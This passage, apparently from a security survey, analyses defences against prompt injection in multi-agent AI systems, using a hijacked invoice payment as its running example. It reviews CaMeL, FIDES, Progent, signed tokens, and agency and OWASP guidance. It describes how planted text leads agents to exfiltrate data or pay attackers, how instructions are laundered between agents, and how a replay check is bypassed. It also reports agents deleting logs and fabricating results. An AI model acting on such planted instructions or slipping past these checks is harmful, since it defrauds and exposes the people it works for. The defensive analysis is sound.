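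Rules enforced in code seem harder for attackers to adapt to than filters, though the evidence is thin. Progent, another system of this type, uses a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them. Of five defenses that had stopped nearly all the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, it was the only one that Ma and colleagues' adapted attacks didn't weaken. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with a small open-weight model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool the rule-writing model did no better, at 2.6%. However, the study tried only one handwritten attack, which may have been weak. Progent also reduced the task completion rate from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

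### Labels that follow the data

AgentCap's rule for recipients depends on knowing where a value came from. Some systems track this for all the data an agent handles. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, every piece of data has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything computed from several inputs is trusted only if all of them are:

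T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

Before an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the action if the decision to take it or any of its arguments is untrusted.

Applied naively, this makes an agent nearly useless. Once its model has read an invoice, everything the model writes is untrusted and the agent can't pay anyone. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's input. The runtime stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can use in a tool call without seeing the content. To get information about the text, the main model can query a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The operator can restrict the answer to yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction.

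CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes a stricter separation. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model where needed, records the origin of each value and checks the operator's policies before every tool call. CaMeLoT itself is a successor that adds verification of the plan before it runs. For the chair invoice, the program might look like this:

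```
invoice = read_file("invoice-4471.pdf")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account should we pay?", invoice)
send_money(account, amount_cents=600000)
```

No text in the invoice can add a fourth line to the program, so an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger would have no effect. But the quarantined model can still return 88213045, and the unchanged program then pays the attacker. A policy that lets only trusted account numbers reach `send_money` would prevent this, but once again it would also block Oakline's real number.

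In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions, and FIDES with its policies carried out none. The next table shows the percentage of tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
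| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

A better model makes fewer mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of the banking tasks failed because the policies worked as intended. In those tasks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow what it said, such as by scheduling a payment, which is a routine job for an invoice agent.

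CaMeL's reported loss of performance is smaller. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections succeeded within its threat model. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates ways to leak information indirectly, for example by triggering errors.

### Losing the label between agents

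Labels help only if each agent passes them on to the next. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

The database agent and the orchestrator handled the planted text as untrusted data, and it didn't change their programs. But the orchestrator then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. If the orchestrator had signed its message, the signature would have been valid.

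The problem extends beyond that one setup. They prove that using CaMeL in every agent can't guarantee the system's control flow if at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely use tool results in their instructions to each other. Their remedy is to split each message into two parts. The first contains instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The second carries data in variables, with the labels attached.

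Across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with split messages. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without either defense. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, so a low success rate is weak evidence of security against an attacker who deliberately targets the boundary.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because a model had to plan before seeing the data. The implementation can also fail to track untrusted data that affects a value only through an if-statement.

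Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of these tests without policies on tool arguments, so the tests measured whether an attacker could add actions, not whether it could change an account number. To protect the payment, the intake agent's record has to include an "untrusted" label on the account number, and the payment agent has to respect that label. If an operator configures agents to trust any validly signed internal message, the payment agent will treat the number as trusted despite the label.

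Some systems try to find where a value came from by searching earlier inputs for the same text. *AGATE* (2026) identifies two problems with this method. An agent may rewrite the value, for example by removing the spaces from an account number, and an attacker may reuse text that also appears in a legitimate source.

### Checking an independent record

With either labels or protected arguments, the company still needs a trusted source for Oakline's account number. The obvious source is a supplier register, a database that lists each supplier's bank account. Before paying, ordinary code looks up Oakline's registered number and holds the payment if it differs from the one in the record. A simpler design ignores the number on the invoice and always pays the registered account.

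The code should take the supplier's identity from the purchase order, because an attacker who can edit the invoice could replace Oakline's name with that of another registered supplier. Nobody should update the register from an invoice. The answer must also come from the register itself. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that attackers could fool by planting a message that looked like a directory's reply. A revised version accepted a value only if it came in reply to a lookup that the agent itself had made. This blocked the tested attack without causing more false alarms, but it doesn't help if the attacker can forge the lookup or has compromised the directory.

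A register takes work to maintain, and it will delay some honest payments because new suppliers aren't in it yet and existing ones change banks. A person then has to decide whether to pay, preferably after calling the supplier on the phone number in the register, not the one on the invoice. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirming too many actions and that attackers can manipulate them. If 2 invoices in 100 don't match the register, an employee can make two careful phone calls, but someone who has to approve all 100 will probably start approving them without checking.

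Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks in which untrusted text has to lead to a consequential action the deepest open problem in this area. Paying invoices is such a task, but the company can solve the account number part because it can store the correct number in advance. There's no similar register for how much to refund a customer who has sent in a complaint.

### A test of signed tokens and an independent policy

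Safin and colleagues combined several of these measures in a pipeline with four roles. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, which gathers information. A validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor carries out approved tasks on a test database of email records. Only the researcher and the validator are language models.

The executor acts only if it has a single-use token tied to the task and permission from a "policy oracle", ordinary code that independently works out whether the action is allowed. Safin and colleagues call the token signed, though it uses a shared-key code. The executor runs in a sandbox, so the researchers could record real changes to the data without risk to a live system.

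In the main attack, a compromised routine replaced the validator and approved everything. It also had the secret key, so its tokens were valid. The researchers then switched the two protections on and off.

| Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Token only | 100% |
| Policy only | 0% |
| Token and policy | 0% |

With both protections on, all the safe tasks still went through. The token made no difference because the attack was designed so that the attacker could produce valid ones. The policy scored perfectly in the main runs, but it used the same list of safe and unsafe tasks that the researchers used for scoring, so it could hardly be wrong. A handwritten policy without access to the list also stopped every unsafe task, but the same team had written both the policy and the 60 tasks. The results show that ordinary code can contain a compromised validator if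 its rules are right, though writing the right rules for a real company is the harder part.

A second attack hid a forged approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. It never led to an unsafe action, even without the token and the policy, because it made the validator more likely to reject tasks. But the validator also rejected 49.1% of the safe tasks. When Safin and colleagues added a model that removed claims of approval before the validator saw them, wrongful rejections fell to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the policy stopped all of those. So a filter too unreliable to provide security can still help safe tasks get through. The forged approvals were easy to spot, though, and subtler ones might get past the filter more often.

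This kind of policy wouldn't have saved the $6,000 by itself. It checks which action an agent requests and on which resources, and paying a supplier invoice is permitted. The policy would also have had to compare the account with the register.

### What still needs a signature

All these checks depend on data that an attacker would like to forge. If a relay could change a label from "untrusted" to "trusted", the payment agent would accept the attacker's account number, so the intake agent's runtime should sign the label together with the value. The connection to the register needs mutual authentication, or an attacker could impersonate the register. When an employee approves a payment, the signed approval should include the account number they saw. The operator also has to protect the policies, because an attacker who can rewrite them could make them allow a fraudulent payment.

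Permission tokens need signatures for the same reason. Without them, a compromised agent could write its own token for a hundred payments. It also matters who has the signing key. In Safin and colleagues' test the attacker had it, but in AgentCap only the policy engine can sign the original tokens. An attacker who misleads or takes over an agent therefore can't issue a new permission, but can misuse any the agent already has.

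### A false entry in a trusted record

Suppose the attacker instead persuades an employee to change Oakline's bank account number in the supplier register to the attacker's own. A month later, Oakline sends a genuine invoice for forty chairs. The record fits the schema and matches the purchase order, and the payment agent has permission to pay $6,000. The account number comes from the register, so it has a "trusted" label and matches the register. Every check passes, and the agent pays the attacker.

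Tests of these systems are poorly suited to finding this problem. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so none of those attacks could come through a field they had wrongly trusted. Operators don't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Some attacks that still worked on GPT-4o with AgentCap put the attacker's value in a field that the policy hadn't marked as untrusted.

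The company can make a false entry less likely by requiring a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes the register, and it can limit the damage by capping payments to recently changed accounts. If a false entry still gets through, the company may not find out until Oakline writes to ask why it hasn't been paid for the chairs.

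## What published guidance asks for beyond identity and integrity checks

Most companies that deploy agents will probably take their security measures from published guidance rather than research papers. This guidance usually lists authentication or signing near the top. But the Oakline payment went wrong even though authentication and signing both worked, so the company also needed to know what else to check and why.

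### The guide from six government agencies

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give detailed guidance on identity. Each agent should have its own keys or certificates, and a registry should list every agent with its permitted roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. Agents should give fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call and attest that they are running unmodified code. The agencies also recommend signing commands and protecting task definitions and constraints against alteration.

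One guide recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation". Mutual TLS does not provide non-repudiation, because either end of a connection could have written the data in a recording of it. This matters little to an operator who follows the whole guide, since it also calls for signed commands, which provide the missing evidence.

Many of the other recommendations have little to do with identity:

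- Operators should validate everything an agent reads, filter it for injected instructions, and check that the system has interpreted its context correctly before it acts.
- They should confirm the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources, validate what tools return, and have redundant agents check each other's work.
- A central policy service should authorize each request, and agents should have only the permissions their tasks need.
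- Each agent should have a trust score that falls when the agent behaves anomalously.
- Several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve those with high stakes. Designers or operators should decide which actions need a person, and never leave that decision to the agents.

The agencies also advise operators to isolate agents from one another and limit their request rates.

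The agencies give general reasons for these measures. Input controls can partly mitigate common risks, outputs are among the few concrete things an operator can monitor, and overlapping controls avoid a single point of failure. These reasons are reasonable, but the agencies don't explain what mutual TLS and signatures leave unchecked. They never state outright that a message can come from the right agent, arrive intact and still be false.

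Their example scenarios come closer. In one, partial failures lead some agents to make up results, which downstream agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, whose output compromises another agent and spreads more false information. In the procurement scenario described earlier, the attacker acts under the agent's genuine identity and the logs look normal. The agencies blame the damage on excessive privileges, implicit trust and weak identity controls. Weak identity controls explain little of it, since stronger authentication of the procurement agent would only have confirmed that it was genuine.

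In a third scenario, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

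If the company in the invoice example had followed the whole guide, the certificates, signatures and attestation would have detected nothing wrong. The policy service would have allowed the payment, because paying suppliers is the payment agent's job. The intake agent's trust score would have been high if its earlier records had been accurate. A redundant intake agent would have read the same hidden line. An injection filter might have caught the line.

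Two other measures could have prevented the $6,000 loss. Human approval could have caught the problem if the employee had looked at the visible page of the invoice or called Oakline, and so could confirming critical details against multiple sources, if one of them had been the supplier register. The agencies don't say that these sources must be independent of the sender, although they do ask for independence when several monitoring systems check one another.

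The agencies' most effective advice for this company, given in the introduction, is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that took this literally would not let an agent pay suppliers. The agencies still give advice on approving high-stakes actions, presumably because they expect some organizations to use agents for such actions anyway.

### OWASP's guidelines for messages between agents

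OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The entry on messages between agents, ASI07, has nine guidelines (OWASP, 2025). The developer Will Velida quotes several of them and writes sample code for each in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*.

One guideline recommends encrypting the connection, giving each agent separate credentials and using mutual authentication. Another recommends nonces, session identifiers and timestamps tied to the task to protect against replay. Under the guideline on message integrity, operators should sign messages and hash both the content and its context, but also look for hidden or modified instructions in natural language. The guideline recommends doing this with "intent-diffing", which should detect tampering with goals and parameters.

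OWASP puts signatures and checks on meaning in the same guideline, which makes clear that operators need both. But the wording blurs the difference between them. A signature reveals changes made to the instructions after signing, but not instructions that were already hidden in the text when it was signed.

Velida writes, more plainly than the OWASP guideline does, that a compromised agent may produce responses that are "cryptographically valid but semantically wrong". His code shows how hard it is to act on this warning.

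The code is for an imagined health app in which one agent fetches a user's records and another gives advice based on them. To check intent, it tests whether a response contains the type of data the user asked about, such as sleep, and whether the response is suspiciously long. Velida presents this as a way to catch manipulated health records. The checks would catch an agent that answered a question about sleep with data about weight. But they would miss an agent that changed a sleep score from 55 to 85, because the response would still have the right field and the same length. Velida acknowledges that the check is only structural and suggests adding a scan for known injection phrases and an automated comparison of meaning.

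The replay check in the same code can be bypassed because the signature covers hashes of the content and context but not the nonce, the time or the recipient. Anyone who has recorded a signed message can send it again with a new nonce and the current time, and it will pass. The code also stores a fingerprint that would identify the repeated message, but never looks it up.

A replay check has a clear purpose, so a tester would find this bug quickly by resending an old message with a new nonce and seeing the receiver accept it. It is much less clear how to test whether an intent check works.

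An operator who reads only ASI07 will also miss some of the danger. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement of the list by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, summarizes the entry as spoofed messages that misdirect whole groups of agents. Signatures are a good defense against spoofing, but the problems they don't address are mostly in other entries. ASI01 covers agents hijacked by hidden prompts, ASI08 covers false signals that spread through automated pipelines, and ASI09 covers people who approve harmful actions after reading a confident explanation. The chair invoice involves both ASI01 and ASI08.

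OWASP's more recent work puts greater emphasis on containment. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its separate top 10 for language model applications. Excessive agency, which roughly means giving a system more tools or permissions than it needs, now ranks third. OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to enforcement while agents run. In the announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the language model list, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what these systems can access, decide and do.

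### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* for comment in February 2026. NIST asks what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and whether the data that identifies it should stay fixed or change with the task. Beyond identity, NIST asks which controls prevent direct and indirect prompt injection and how to limit the damage when an injection happens, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

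NIST published some answers in August in *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on the public comments. It criticizes five common practices: sharing a person's credentials with an agent, using long-lived keys and tokens, granting broad access, running agents under a user's own account, and relying too heavily on human approval. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and colleagues (2026), came out in October.

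The August post mostly recommends existing standards. Each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Tokens should work only for a holder who can prove possession of a key, which would make stolen tokens like those in the Drift thefts much less useful. For permissions, NIST suggests Rich Authorization Requests, a standard for authorizing a narrowly described action instead of a broad category of actions. It also mentions transaction tokens, an emerging specification for passing authority along a chain of agents while narrowing it at each step.

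These measures help contain a misled agent, but they don't show whether its messages are true. Even an authorization limited to one payment to one account gives no protection if the agent copied the account number from a tampered invoice. The post doesn't discuss how an agent should treat claims from another agent, which is understandable in a post about identity.

NIST warns against relying on permissions alone, because even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. Like Costa and colleagues, NIST also warns that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. It compares this to attacks that send login prompts to a person's phone until they accept one.

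NIST mentions a possible remedy called "flight plans", in which the user approves a plan for the agent's actions. In the invoice example, a plan to "pay invoice 4471 to Oakline's registered account" would rule out the attacker's account, but a plan to "pay invoice 4471" would not.

According to NIST, thoughtless approvals also undermine non-repudiation, a term it uses here more broadly than cryptographers do. If an employee approves a payment without reading it and their key signs the approval, an outsider can still verify which key signed but has no evidence that the employee understood the payment.

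### What AWS and RAND say about signed messages

AWS describes the purpose of signing more carefully than most. Its page on messages between agents distinguishes who sent a message from whether the content is what the sender sent. The page explains how signatures protect content after it leaves the connection, while a separate page covers authentication. The description does not imply that signed content is correct.

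But a receiver also needs to know whether the sender was right, which the AWS page doesn't discuss. It tells receiving agents to verify signatures before acting on instructions from other agents, and warns that an agent that skips this step may act on forged or altered instructions. A developer could easily conclude that an instruction with a valid signature is ready to carry out. The alarms AWS recommends wouldn't catch one signed but false invoice record, because they detect signing by agents that should only verify, or a sudden rise in signing that suggests a runaway loop. Signing is only part of AWS's advice, and companion pages cover workflow controls and trust boundaries between agents.

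*Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, from the US research organization RAND, repeats six principles from a software consultancy: authentication, authorization, encryption, audit logs, data integrity and zero trust. RAND says that together these help "prevent misuse propagation across system boundaries". Authorization can do this by limiting what the next agent may do. But one legitimate agent can pass an injection to another without violating authentication, encryption or data integrity, which on this list means only that nobody altered the message in transit.

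A guide could prevent the misunderstanding with a disclaimer like the one in the rules for extended validation certificates. For agents, this would be enough: "A valid signature shows which key signed a message and that the message has not changed, but not that the message is true or safe to act on."

### The recommendations side by side

The table compares the four documents with the most detailed advice.

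| Document | Identity | Integrity and freshness | Content | Authority and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Mutual TLS, agent registry, attestation | Signed commands, integrity and freshness checks on messages | Input validation, injection filters, confirmation against multiple sources | Authorization of each request, trust scores, approval by agents and people |
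| OWASP, entry ASI07 | Mutual authentication with separate credentials for each agent | Signatures over content and context, nonces, timestamps | Checks for hidden instructions, intent-diffing | Rules at gateways about what each agent can do |
| NIST, August post | Separate credentials for each agent, tied to its user or operator | Tokens that work only with the holder's key | No specific measure | Narrow permissions, sparing use of human approval |
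| AWS, page on messages | On a separate page | Signatures that the receiver verifies before acting | No specific measure | On separate pages |

Only the six agencies and OWASP recommend specific checks on content. The agencies' recommendations are broader, and their advice to confirm critical details against multiple sources comes closest to what the invoice company needed.

### Which recommendations an operator can test

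A recommendation is specific enough to test when two people could check the same system against it and agree on whether it passes. Many of the recommendations about identity, integrity and permissions meet this standard, but most of those about content don't.

| Recommendation | Possible test | What the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Verify signatures before acting | Change one byte of a signed message and send it. | Very little |
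| Reject replayed messages | Resend an old message, first unchanged and then with a new nonce and time. | How long a message stays valid |
| Refuse unregistered agents | Connect with a valid certificate that isn't in the registry. | Very little |
| Authorize each request | Withdraw a permission during a session and repeat the call. | What the rules should allow |
| Hold requests to delete logs | Ask an agent to delete a log. | Who reviews the request |
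| Confirm critical details against multiple sources | Put a wrong value in one source. | Which details are critical, and which sources are independent |
| Filter for injected instructions | Run known attacks, then adapted ones. | How many misses and false alarms to accept |
| Lower trust after anomalous behavior | None until someone defines "anomalous" | How to calculate the score and what a low score should trigger |
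| Compare intent | None until someone defines the comparison | What to compare, how, and how much difference to allow |

This imbalance could affect audits. An auditor working from these documents will find it easiest to check certificates, signatures and permissions, and the invoice company would have passed all three checks.

The guidance is vague partly because agent security is hard to test. The six agencies acknowledge that tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They say the resulting gaps can make reliable validation nearly impossible. A pass mark for injection filters would be hard to set, because a filter that stops every standard attack may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

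Intent comparison is the least defined of these measures. The guideline Velida quotes doesn't specify which texts to compare. Velida proposes comparing a request with the response. An operator could also compare the user's original request with the version that reaches an agent several handoffs later, which might reveal a lost requirement, or compare a message with the action that follows it, which might reveal a hijacked agent.

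He suggests doing this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This could detect a response on the wrong subject, but two invoice records that differ only in the account number would probably have nearly identical embeddings. A threshold strict enough to separate them would also reject many legitimate messages that differ slightly in wording.

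A better way to measure similarity wouldn't solve the invoice problem either. The company wanted to pay Oakline $6,000 for forty chairs, and the intake agent's record describes that payment. The intent is the same, and only the account number is wrong. Comparing intent may catch an agent that starts doing a different job, but catching a wrong account number requires comparing it with the correct one.

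When a requirement can be written as a formula, operators can replace intent comparison with a code check like the one Chen and colleagues used. They can count the violations the check misses and the correct decisions it rejects.

The agencies' advice on multiple sources needs less work. If the invoice company checks account numbers against the supplier register, someone can test that check by submitting an invoice with a wrong number and seeing whether the payment agent's runtime holds the payment.
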